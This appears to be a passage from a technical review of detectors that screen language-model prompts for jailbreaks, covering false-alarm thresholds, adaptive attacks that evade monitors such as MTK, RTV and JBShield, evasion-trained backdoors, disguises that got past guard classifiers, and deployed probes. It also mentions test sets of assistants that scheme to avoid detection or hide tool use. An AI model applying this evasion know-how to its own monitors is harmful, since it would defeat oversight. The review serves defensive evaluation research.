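Thresholds also transferred poorly between datasets. On the probe's scale from 0 to 1, the best threshold was 0.01 for some datasets and 0.73 for another. A distance score has no obvious protection against this, because its threshold is also set using a sample of known prompts. A one-class distance is probably more vulnerable than either method in the table, because it has no harmful examples to help distinguish the differences between sources that matter from those that don't.

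### High AUROC, few detections

In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) later repeated the procedure with 13 benchmarks and three open models. They compared each unseen set of attacks with the same pool of harmless prompts and reported detection rates at a 1% false alarm rate. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's detection rate averaged 31% across datasets and ranged from 4.9% to 77.7%.

They also tried adding a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to label the input as malicious or benign. The probe uses the hidden state at the end of this instruction, and the software then removes the instruction so that it can't affect the answer. The table shows some of the results for AdvBench (plain harmful requests), WildJailbreak (jailbreaks), and Mosscap (attempts to extract a password).

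| Model and unseen attacks | AUROC | Detected at 1% false alarms | AUROC with instruction | Detected at 1% with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench | 0.983 | 77.7% | 0.996 | 94.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, WildJailbreak | 0.917 | 18.0% | 0.961 | 42.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Mosscap | 0.828 | 4.9% | 0.839 | 31.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B, AdvBench | 0.980 | 21.0% | 0.993 | 83.7% |
| Gemma-4-12B, WildJailbreak | 0.960 | 7.8% | 0.974 | 35.3% |

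On AdvBench, the probes for Llama and Gemma had almost the same AUROC, but Llama's caught 78% of the attacks and Gemma's only 21%. On WildJailbreak, Gemma's probe had an AUROC of 0.96 but caught fewer than 8% of the attacks. In both Gemma results, the highest-scoring 1% of harmless prompts must have scored higher than most of the attacks.

The wording of the instruction had a similar effect. On Llama, asking for the meaningless labels "A" or "B" raised the average AUROC by 3.6 points, nearly as much as the 3.8 points from asking for "malicious" or "benign". But the meaningless labels lowered the average detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate by 8.4 percentage points, while the meaningful ones raised it by 19.6.

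David and Fomin computed the direction from the average harmless state to the average harmful state, leaving out one source of attacks, and used it to rank attacks from that source against harmless prompts. They did not test a distance score, but this method is close to one, and much like a score based on the refusal direction. Its AUROC was 0.93 on Llama, 0.96 on Qwen3.5-9B and 0.74 on Gemma, where an added instruction raised it to about 0.93. A simple direction can therefore rank unseen attacks well, though David and Fomin don't report how many it would catch at a strict threshold.

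### When attacks are rare

False alarms matter so much because most traffic is harmless. Let $\pi$ be the share of prompts that are attacks, $T$ the detection rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate. The precision is then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1-\pi)F}$$

Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 100 are attacks. A detector with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would catch 95 attacks and flag 49,995 harmless prompts, so only 0.19% of its alarms would be correct. A detector with an 80% detection rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate would catch only 80 attacks, but it would flag about 1,000 harmless prompts, so 7.4% of its alarms would be correct.

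A detector that catches 80% of harmful prompts would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.008%, or one in 12,500 harmless prompts, for half its alarms to be correct. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, an experimenter would have to test about 37,500 harmless prompts and get no false alarms. Most of the experiments on distance scores used between 100 and 1,000 harmless prompts.

The real share of attacks varies between services, and so do the consequences of an alarm. If an alarm only triggers a second check that uses more resources, checking 5% of prompts may be practical. If an alarm blocks the prompt, the first detector would refuse about 50,000 harmless requests to stop 95 attacks.

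### The price of a strict threshold

Derya and Sunar tested RTV on their 164 jailbreaks optimised against JBShield. RTV caught all of them at a 5% false-alarm rate, but only 133 (81%) at a stricter threshold with a 1% rate. Among a million prompts containing 100 such attacks, the stricter threshold would miss 19 more attacks and raise about 40,000 fewer false alarms. Even then, only 0.8% of the prompts it flagged would be attacks.

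The 1% figure is also uncertain. Derya and Sunar used 200 comparison prompts, half of them harmless and half plain harmful requests that RTV is meant to let through, so a 1% rate is only two prompts. A test of this size can't measure performance at a 0.1% rate.

*When Benchmarks Lie* has enough harmless prompts to examine stricter thresholds. It gives these detection rates for its trained probe on unseen datasets:

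| Type of attack | 4.4% false alarms | 3.0% false alarms | 0.4% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 67.0% | 63.9% | 45.8% |
| Jailbreaks | 62.7% | 55.6% | 20.4% |
| Password extraction | 63.4% | 54.1% | 11.5% |
| Malicious instructions in tool responses | 94.5% | 87.9% | 24.3% |

Lowering the false-alarm rate from 4.4% to 0.4% changed which attacks were easiest to catch. Detection of malicious instructions in tool responses fell by 70 percentage points, while detection of plain harmful requests fell by 21. A result at a 5% false-alarm rate therefore doesn't reliably show which attacks a detector would still catch at a threshold strict enough for heavy traffic.

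A stricter threshold may also do little to reduce false alarms on unfamiliar prompts. Suppose that 10,000 of the million prompts are harmless but written in a language missing from the reference data, and that the detector behaves as Feng and colleagues' did in the Swahili test. With a 1% false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts, it would flag about 9,900 ordinary prompts and 9,840 in the unfamiliar language. Twenty suitable reference examples would cut the 9,840 to about 760. If the operator instead raised the threshold to bring the rate on ordinary prompts down to 0.1%, false alarms on those prompts would fall to about 990, but the number in the unfamiliar language might hardly change. In that case, the overall false-alarm rate would be about 1.1%, eleven times the target, and nine in ten false alarms would fall on the 1% of prompts written in that language.

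## Tests with prompts optimised to avoid detection

Most attacks in detection experiments were designed to jailbreak the model, without regard to any detector. An attacker who knows about a detector can keep revising a prompt until it jailbreaks the model and scores below the detection threshold. The attacker needs only one such prompt, and many could exist even if the detector catches 99% of existing attacks.

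Other defences for language models have done badly in such tests. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues, who adapted attacks to 12 recent defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the defences' original evaluations had reported almost no successful attacks.

### Detection before and after optimisation

Zhang and colleagues compared Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), their detector based on neighbour ranks, with four earlier detectors that use a model's internals. They adapted GCG prompts to evade each detector in turn and set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged about 5% of ordinary instructions.

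| Detector | Ordinary GCG detected, Llama-2 | Optimised prompts detected, Llama-2 | Optimised prompts detected, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 0% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 0% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 0% |
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 85% |

Results on ordinary GCG prompts were a poor guide to results on the optimised prompts. HiddenDetect was the best of the four earlier detectors on ordinary GCG but caught almost none of the optimised prompts. HSF went from worst of the four to best on Llama-2. The prompts that evaded these detectors still worked as jailbreaks 57% to 81% of the time on Llama-2 and 81% to 92% of the time on Vicuna.

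Derya and Sunar found a similar failure in JBShield, the detector based on a toxic and a jailbreak direction. The original JBShield paper reported that no adapted attacks on Llama-3-8B succeeded, but in Derya and Sunar's tests, 41% to 53% did. Refitting JBShield with different numbers of examples didn't fix the problem. Even with its second stage, which is meant to steer the model back towards safe answers, 24% to 31% of attacks succeeded in the main tests.

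The researchers' own detector, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), caught all the prompts made to evade JBShield, but those prompts weren't aimed at RTV. They then tried two attacks designed to evade RTV itself, with 100 requests each. Four requests in one test and seven in the other drew a harmful answer without being flagged. The 95% confidence interval for the 7% result is about 3% to 14%.

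RTV's 15 measurements of alignment with the refusal direction may be harder to evade than a distance computed from whole hidden states. Derya and Sunar cite a December 2024 study in which Bailey and colleagues showed that attackers can evade Mahalanobis scores on raw activations.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reports a similar result for an image classifier. Mahalanobis distance caught every manipulated image when the attacker ignored the detector, but none when the attacker took it into account. A second detector, fitted to different data, also failed, so the attacker needed to know only the type of detector.

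### How strong the evidence for MTK is

Zhang and colleagues tested 27 versions of their attack against MTK on Llama-2. MTK detected 85% of the prompts on average, but that average includes seven versions that jailbroke the model at most 5% of the time and that MTK always detected. Without those seven, the average is 80%. The lowest detection rate was 29%, for a version that jailbroke the model only 21% of the time.

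The 76% in the table comes from a version chosen for its jailbreak success, not its ability to evade MTK. This choice matters less for the share of attacks that both jailbreak the model and escape detection. Assuming the two outcomes are independent, Zhang and colleagues estimate that share at 17% for the version in the table and at most 19% for any version.

These rates may come from very few prompts. Zhang and colleagues describe test sets with 500 attacks, but 17 of the 20 detection rates for the more successful versions match a multiple of 1/21 to two decimal places. That would be very unlikely unless most versions had about 21 prompts. If so, a rate of 76% is 16 of 21 prompts, with a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 89%.

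Zhang and colleagues set MTK's threshold on instructions from the Dolly collection, which also makes MTK look better than it would in use. In *Beyond AUROC*, an independent test of MTK, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set the threshold the same way and found that MTK flagged 24% of real user prompts on Llama-2 and 25% on Vicuna. When they reset the threshold to allow about 5% false alarms on real prompts, detection of ordinary GCG prompts on Llama-2 fell from 93% to 43%, though they had only 42 of these prompts. On Vicuna, MTK still detected 92% of 500 GCG prompts. They didn't test prompts optimised against MTK, but MTK would probably miss more of those too with a stricter threshold.

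### What RTV's extra cost means

The stronger attack on RTV took 13 times as many search steps per request as the attack on JBShield. Derya and Sunar describe this as 13 times as much computation, although they counted only steps. The number of steps per successful jailbreak was roughly 90 to 100 times as high, because so few attempts succeeded.

An attacker might not need that much computation. Successful attempts took about a third as many steps as the average attempt, which usually ran close to the limit. Giving up earlier on difficult requests would therefore save many steps while losing few successes. A longer search might have succeeded on some of the difficult requests, but this is unknown because the number of steps was capped.

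### Backdoors trained to avoid detection

Min and colleagues tested Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (LCF), their method for detecting unusual changes between layers, against a different kind of attacker, who trains a hidden behaviour, or backdoor, into the model and tries to make it undetectable. The table gives the range of results for three kinds of backdoor in Llama-3-8B as the attacker put increasing weight on avoiding detection.

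| Weight on avoiding detection | Missed by LCF using all layers | Missed by a version using one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0% | 0–27.5% |
| Medium | 0–15.5% | 35–98.5% |
| High | 4–76.5% | 90–100% |

LCF remained effective against two of the backdoors, but at the highest weight it missed 76.5% of attempts with the third. These results don't show how well LCF would detect optimised prompts, because an attacker who trains the model can change how it processes a prompt, while a user can change only the prompt. Min and colleagues leave attacks through the prompt to future work.

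### Why some detectors might be harder to evade

Min and colleagues argue that suppressing a signal in every layer at once is harder than suppressing it in one. Their comparison supports this, since the single-layer version failed much sooner. Zhang and colleagues make a similar argument for MTK, which also uses every layer. But using many layers isn't enough by itself, because HiddenDetect also combines a range of layers and caught almost none of the optimised prompts.

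MTK's ranks also give an attacker no useful gradient, because they change in jumps. Zhang and colleagues therefore had to attack MTK using an approximation of its score, but could target the earlier detectors more directly. The comparison so far partly depends on how well each attack suited its detector, and a better approximation might lower MTK's detection rate.

Some attacks, such as SAA, use random search and don't need gradients. SAA prompts often evaded MTK even though nobody had optimised them against it. Tehabsim and colleagues found that, with thresholds set on real user prompts, MTK caught 11% of SAA prompts on Llama-2, 0.2% on Llama-3-8B and 3% on Vicuna, but all of them on Mistral-7B. On the first three models, the SAA prompts had fewer harmful references among their nearest neighbours than harmless prompts did.

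Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a future attack might keep a prompt's hidden states close to those of harmless prompts throughout the network and still obtain a harmful answer. The SAA result suggests that existing attacks already come close to this on some models.

Derya and Sunar explain RTV's resistance differently. They argue that an attacker has to weaken the model's tendency to refuse, which moves the prompt's measurements away from those typical of harmless prompts. This is puzzling, because the model doesn't refuse harmless prompts either, so a prompt that gets it to comply might be expected to look more like them. The argument also depends on the signs of the cosines, which don't match the paper's definition.

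The results don't clearly show that evading RTV conflicts with jailbreaking the model. Such a conflict should have produced some prompts that evaded RTV but failed to jailbreak the model, but all 11 prompts that evaded it also produced a jailbreak. RTV also misses many PAIR prompts, which were not optimised to evade it. The published formula for the attack on RTV appears to contradict its description in the text, so readers would need the code to determine how strong the attack was.

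### Tests that are too weak to be informative

A detector can keep working under attack only because the attack was weak. In one test in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026), a detector flagged all 20 prompts both before and after an attack. But the attack lowered the average score by only 0.006, and escaping detection required a drop of about 3.7. Even if the attack had been strong, detecting all 20 prompts would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to 14%.

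A high false-alarm rate can also make a detector look robust. One of the image detectors in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* appeared to resist attack only because its threshold flagged 77% of ordinary images.

Some detectors have not been tested with prompts optimised to avoid them. Liu and colleagues did not test TrajGuard, which monitors the model's answer, against an attacker with full access to the model and the defence. They call this kind of attack an open challenge for defences based on hidden states.

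### What an independent test would need

The need for tests against informed attackers is not new. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 guide to testing machine learning defences, lists protection against an adversary who will attack the system as a common reason to study such defences. The tests of the hidden-state detectors MTK, RTV and LCF all came from the teams that built them. Derya and Sunar's attack on JBShield shows why testing by a separate team matters, although they were also proposing a competing detector.

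A fair comparison of detectors would need an independent team to put similar effort into attacking each one. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) is a partial template for such a test. It gives attackers the same access to the target, sets equal query budgets within each category of attack, and measures whether the defended model remains useful. Its attackers control only a single prompt, so a test of hidden-state detectors would also need attackers who know the detector and can inspect the model.

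Measuring an attack's success rate at several amounts of computation would be more useful than measuring it at one. Ehghaghi and colleagues propose plotting the success rate against the computation an attacker uses. On Qwen2.5-7B without a detector, GCG needed more than 17 times as much computation as simple prompt templates to reach a 50% success rate. The tests of MTK and RTV both used attacks based on GCG, so they provide little evidence about attacks that need less computation or that use fluent prompts, such as PAIR.

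The test's results depend as much on the detector's setup as on the attack. The team would need to set the threshold on real traffic before the attack begins and report the resulting false-alarm rate. It should also repeat the test with several reference banks. Tehabsim and colleagues found that MTK's released settings gave the best or second-best average AUROC among about 50 random draws for every model. On Mistral-7B, the detection rate for the same SAA prompts ranged from 0% to 100% when only the reference bank changed. The team would also need to use larger models, since the tests of MTK, RTV and LCF against informed attackers used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

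Small samples can't establish that successful attacks are rare. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of requests can be turned into undetected jailbreaks, a team would need to test about 300 independent requests and see no successes. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that an attacker needs only one technique that works, so even a low success rate may not offer much protection. At RTV's 7% success rate, someone who tried ten unrelated requests would have about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once.

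People would also have to check the answers. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) warns that the choice of judge can reverse a conclusion about whether a defence works. Tehabsim and colleagues examined 40 answers that an automated judge had labelled harmful and found that only three gave harmful help someone could act on. Relying on such a judge can therefore make an attack seem much more successful than it is. Results can also mislead when the attack is weak, because the detector then seems more robust than it is.

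## Comparisons with perplexity filters and guard classifiers, and evidence from deployment

Perplexity filters and guard classifiers also screen prompts, using only the text. A distance score is worth adding only if it catches attacks that these safeguards miss or catches the same attacks with less compute.

### What each safeguard reads

A perplexity filter measures how improbable a language model finds a text. For a prompt $x$ of $N$ tokens, the perplexity is

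$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

If every token in a prompt has a probability of 1/20 given the tokens before it, the prompt's perplexity is 20. Adding a GCG suffix raises the perplexity sharply. For example, if a 20-token request with a perplexity of 20 is followed by 20 suffix tokens that each have a probability of 1/5,000, the whole prompt has a perplexity of 316.

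Researchers began using perplexity filters against jailbreaks in 2023, after GCG appeared, and the filters still suit that attack. Zhang and colleagues note that prompts optimised only to jailbreak the model have high perplexity and are easy to detect. Fluent attacks such as PAIR are hard to detect this way because their wording is about as probable as ordinary writing. Averaging can also hide a suffix in a long prompt, so that 980 ordinary tokens followed by a 20-token suffix can have a perplexity of only 22. Scoring short stretches of text separately would fix this problem, but it wouldn't help with PAIR.

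A guard classifier, such as Meta's widely used Llama Guard, is a second language model that labels text as safe or unsafe. Because it is trained on labelled examples of harm, it should catch undisguised harmful requests, which distance scores often miss. It can fail when the protected model decodes a disguised request but the guard does not.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two such disguises that got past Anthropic's earlier guard classifiers. In one, the attacker scatters pieces of a request through a block of code and has the model reassemble them. In the other, the model answers in substitute words, such as calling chemicals food flavourings, so a classifier that reads only the answer does not detect the harmful content. To fix this, Anthropic had one classifier read the prompt and answer together. These disguises also make the model less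 useful to the attacker. Two of them lowered the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on a test of graduate-level science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%.

An activation detector reuses hidden states that the protected model already computes. It could therefore catch a disguised request once the model has decoded it, if the decoded meaning appears in the states the detector measures.

| Safeguard | What it reads | Extra computation | Should catch | Likely to miss |
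|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Token probabilities | Little, if the protected model supplies them | GCG suffixes, encoded text | Fluent jailbreaks, plain harmful requests |
| Guard classifier | Text | A run of a second model | Plain harmful requests, readable jailbreaks | Disguises that the guard can't interpret |
| Distance score | Hidden states | A small calculation | Prompts that the model processes in an unusual way | Harmful prompts whose states look ordinary |

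### Adding a distance to a guard classifier

Feng and colleagues tested whether a distance score improves a guard classifier's detection of unfamiliar failures. Released guard models are hard to use for this because their developers may have trained them on the attacks in the test. The researchers therefore trained their own guards on 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, leaving out seven kinds of failure. To check this, they asked a language model to look for those failures in a sample of the training data. It usually reported them in fewer than 1% of conversations, and most of those reports were mistakes.

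Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), has a test set for each omitted failure. Besides jailbreaks, the sets cover assistants that pretend a missing or failed software tool worked, hide their use of tools, write insecure code, scheme to avoid detection, flatter users excessively, or try to control them. The table shows the share of bad conversations that guards built from Gemma 2 9B caught. Each guard's threshold allows false alarms on 1% of familiar safe conversations.

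| Test set | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling behaviour | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
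| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

Feng and colleagues report that average recall rose from 39% to 45%. That average includes the familiar unsafe conversations, which every version catches about equally well. Across the seven unseen failures alone, average recall was 31.3% for the guard by itself, 38.1% with Mahalanobis distance and 39.2% with both detectors. The gain on unseen failures is therefore slightly larger than the overall gain, but the monitors still missed about three-fifths of unseen failures on average.

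Detection improved most for jailbreaks. Of the 583 in the test, adding Mahalanobis distance to the guard caught about 107 more than the guard alone, and adding both Mahalanobis distance and perplexity caught about 138 more. Adding only perplexity caught about 86 more, so it remains useful as part of a larger system. However, Feng and colleagues used a more elaborate perplexity method than the filters of 2023. They fine-tuned a language model on safe conversations and measured the perplexity of each test conversation as a whole. Because both the perplexity and Mahalanobis scores covered whole conversations, including the assistant's answers, the results don't show how many jailbreaks the detectors would catch before the model answered.

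The failures involving tools and code remained almost undetected. Perplexity missed deception about tools because only a few tokens in those conversations were unusual, and averaging diluted them. It helped more with excessive flattery, which affects many more tokens. Feng and colleagues also plotted the activations of a larger guard model. Familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe, and Mahalanobis distance brought the largest relative gains on failures far from that line. Those relative gains can be misleading, since detection of hidden tool use on Gemma tripled but still reached only 8.5%.

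### Either detector, or the sum of both

Feng and colleagues motivate the combination with a simple rule that flags a conversation if the guard classifies it as unsafe or the other detector classifies it as unfamiliar. However, they tested a weighted sum of the two scores, which can give different results.

Suppose both scores are on the same scale. The either-detector rule flags a conversation when at least one score exceeds 5, while the sum rule flags it when their sum exceeds 8.

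| Guard score | Distance score | Either-detector rule | Sum rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 4.5 | Passes | Flagged |
| 1 | 6 | Passes the guard, flagged for distance | Passes |

The sum can detect a conversation that is somewhat suspicious on both measures. But a guard score that strongly indicates safety can cancel out an unusual distance, which is a problem if the guard assigns that score to a harmful conversation unlike its training data. The either-detector rule avoids this problem but can raise the false alarm rate. If each detector flags 1% of harmless conversations, together they flag between 1% and 2%. An operator who wants at most 1% overall could set each detector's threshold to flag 0.5%, but each would then miss more attacks. MOOD's recall figures apply only to the sum.

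### A larger guard or more training data

Feng and colleagues compared guards of three sizes from the Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Every method improved with size. But when they added a detector of unfamiliar conversations to the smallest guard, the best combination matched or beat the largest guard alone, which has about 20 times as many parameters.

The Mahalanobis version also adds little computation, since it uses activations that the guard already computes. However, the combined monitor flagged nearly all harmless conversations in Swahili. A different combination flagged only 1.1% of them. For this version, the researchers asked a separate instruction-following model how certain it was that a conversation was acceptable, then added its uncertainty to the guard's score. Average recall was 41.2%. This monitor caught 52.5% of jailbreaks, fewer than the Mahalanobis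 combination, and it requires running another model.

More varied training data improved detection of only some failures. Feng and colleagues trained guards on six of the seven failure types and tested them on the one left out. To check whether variety itself helped, they compared each guard with a pool of guards that were each trained on only one extra type. Training on all six together clearly improved detection of hidden tool use and scheming, but for most of the other failures it did little better than the pool. An operator therefore can't assume that a guard trained on many known failures will detect a new one.

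### Contrastive prototypes against Llama Guard 3

Qiu and Li compared their prototype detector, JDPI, with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3. JDPI measures distances between text embeddings from a separate encoder, so the comparison tests the scoring method rather than the value of the protected model's hidden states. They used the three datasets from their other tests and added BeaverTails, in which each label applies to a question and its answer together.

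| Test set | AUROC, Llama Guard 3 | AUROC, JDPI |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 0.678 | 0.986 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.728 | 0.990 |
| BeaverTails | 0.704 | 0.877 |
| TomGibbs | 0.654 | 0.964 |

JDPI outperformed Llama Guard by a wide margin on every collection, but Qiu and Li fitted JDPI to labelled examples from each one and used Llama Guard as released. Llama Guard also has its own list of prohibited categories, which may not match the labels in these collections.

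JDPI's transfer results allow a fairer comparison. On WildJailbreak, Llama Guard classified 71.2% of prompts correctly. JDPI managed only 61.3% when fitted to TomGibbs, but did much better than Llama Guard when fitted to the overlapping WildGuardMix collection. An operator with labelled examples similar to the expected traffic could therefore do much better with JDPI than with a general-purpose guard, while one with poorly matched examples could do worse.

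### MTK against SelfDefend and SmoothLLM

Zhang and colleagues also compared MTK, their neighbour-rank detector, with two safeguards that don't use hidden states: SelfDefend, which has a GPT model judge the prompt, and SmoothLLM, which alters it. These are the mean AUROCs over ten attacks:

| Protected model | MTK | SelfDefend | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.940 | 0.848 | 0.558 |
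| Llama-3-8B | 0.944 | 0.837 | 0.814 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.953 | 0.848 | 0.537 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.923 | 0.855 | 0.578 |

MTK beat SelfDefend in 36 of the 40 combinations of model and attack. Its largest advantages were on DrAttack and on JailJudge, a collection of jailbreaks on which SelfDefend's AUROC was about 0.62. MTK also did better on PAP's persuasive prompts, where SelfDefend scored about 0.80. SelfDefend's largest lead was for SAA on Vicuna, where it scored 0.948 and MTK scored 0.835.

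SmoothLLM was much less consistent. Its AUROC was 0.970 for GCG on Llama-3-8B but 0.180 for DrAttack on Llama-2-7B, far worse than guessing. Small changes to the text can easily break a GCG suffix but may leave the meaning of other jailbreaks intact.

AUROC may understate how well SelfDefend would work in practice. For several attacks, SelfDefend's AUROC is just below 0.95 on all four models, which is about what a yes-or-no verdict would score if it caught nearly every attack and flagged about 10% of harmless prompts. If SelfDefend works this way, its AUROC describes a single operating point, and the gap on those attacks comes from false alarms rather than missed attacks. The harmless test set included pseudo-malicious prompts, which SelfDefend often flags.

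### Running costs

Hua and colleagues timed their contrastive detectors on LLaVA, which took 0.638 seconds to process a prompt.

| Step | Nearest-neighbour version | Mahalanobis version |
|---|---|---|
| Projection to 256 numbers | 0.022 s | 0.028 s |
| Distance calculation | 0.004 s | 0.008 s |
| Total | 0.026 s | 0.036 s |
| Share of prompt processing time | About 4% | About 5.5% |

The projection takes most of the extra time. Both versions use the same kind of projection network, but its measured times differ by 0.006 seconds between them, more than the 0.004-second difference between their distance calculations. So the timings don't clearly show that one version is faster. Both versions need less than 0.015 gigabytes of extra memory.

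Min and colleagues report an even smaller overhead for Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (LCF), which has no projection network. The detector changed throughput on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B by no more than 0.1%. This isn't directly comparable with the 4% to 5.5%, because throughput probably includes the time spent generating answers. If LLaVA took ten seconds to generate an answer, Hua and colleagues' nearest-neighbour detector would add only about 0.25% to the total time.

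MTK compares a prompt with 1,600 references at 32 layers, which involves about 210 million pairs of numbers. This is less arithmetic than a 7-billion-parameter model needs to process a single token. Zhang and colleagues found that using only the second half of the layers gave competitive accuracy with roughly half the computation.

Guard classifiers usually need far more computation than activation detectors because they run another model. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's original classifiers added 23% to the computation needed to run the protected model. They estimate that a linear probe covering every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many. This favours activation detectors over guard classifiers, but it doesn't favour distance scores over trained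 probes, which need just as little computation.

### Trained probes in Gemini

Google DeepMind has deployed activation monitors in public versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them. The monitors are probes trained on labelled examples to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They don't measure how far a prompt is from ordinary traffic.

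The main difficulty was prompt length. A simple linear probe scores every token and averages the scores, so a short harmful request can disappear among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. The researchers' preferred probe instead averages over a moving window of ten tokens and keeps the highest result:

$$\bar v_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j}, \qquad s(x) = \max_t \bar v_t$$

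Here $v_j$ is the score for token $j$, and $\alpha_j$ is the token's learned weight. A harmful passage can then raise the final score no matter how long the rest of the prompt is. Training on long prompts directly also worked, but it took 22 times as much compute.

Kramár and colleagues tested the probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared them with the same model prompted to act as a text classifier.

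| | Simple linear probe | Preferred probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless cybersecurity questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Long harmless prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
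| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The preferred probe was better than the text classifier on known jailbreaks and long attacks, but it missed about twice as many attacks that unfolded over several turns or that another model had rewritten as stories. Fluent rewrites are therefore hard to detect with trained probes as well as with distance scores.

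On an overall error measure that gives most weight to false alarms on ordinary prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.04%, compared with 2.50% for one version of the probe and 2.64% for the preferred version. These figures, from the paper's own results table, don't support its statement that the 2.50% version outperformed every language model tested as a classifier.

The best results came from combining the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The system accepts the probe's decision when its score is very low or very high and sends the rest of the prompts to Gemini. Sending about 8% of prompts gave a lower error than either method alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide. One such combination cost about a fiftieth as much as running the text classifier on every prompt. All these figures come from test sets, so they don't measure how many attacks the deployed probes catch.

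### Trained probes in Claude

Anthropic's system, described by Cunningham and colleagues, also begins with a trained probe. It reads activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model processes the conversation and writes its answer. The probe learned from conversations labelled for harmful content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When its running score gets too high, a guard classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

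$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The probe takes little compute to decide when to run the guard, and its score also helps detect attacks. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, combining the probe with a guard stopped more attacks than combining two guards of different sizes. The two guards tended to make the same mistakes, and the probe's mistakes were less correlated with theirs. MOOD showed a similar benefit from adding activations to a text classifier, although both signals came from its guard.

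Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real Claude traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, recording its decisions without enforcing them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the guard, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. Some of these would-be refusals may have been real attacks, so false alarms affected at most 0.05% of traffic. The system's narrow subject probably helped keep this rate low. When Anthropic released the more capable Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it said it had deliberately made that model's classifiers cautious and that harmless requests would sometimes trigger them.

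The system needed 3.5% as much computation as the researchers' version of the earlier classifiers. If that version added about 23% to the computation needed to run the model, as the original classifiers did, the new system would add roughly 0.8%.

People paid to attack the system made about 198,000 attempts over 1,736 hours. They found one serious weakness, defined as a method that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. No method worked on all eight. The rate was 0.005 serious weaknesses per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the earlier classifiers. With only one success, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.0001 to 0.028, so the test doesn't establish that the new system is harder to break.

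Neither Google DeepMind's paper nor Anthropic's describes a distance score in the company's deployed system. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a two-stage system at OpenAI, in which a fast text classifier checks whether a conversation is about a sensitive topic such as biology before a more compute-intensive one examines it. Companies that can produce large labelled training sets for a particular danger have good reason to prefer trained classifiers, because a distance score would also flag unusual requests unrelated to weapons or cyberattacks.

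A distance score could still work as the first stage of such a system. Anthropic's probe sends 5.5% of traffic for a second check, so the 5% false-alarm rate at which many researchers test distance scores could be workable. But the distance score would have to catch at least as many attacks as a trained probe that uses about as much compute. The Mahalanobis score in *When Benchmarks Lie* missed more attacks than the trained probe did, and the guard can't correct a first stage's misses because it checks only the traffic that the first stage flags.
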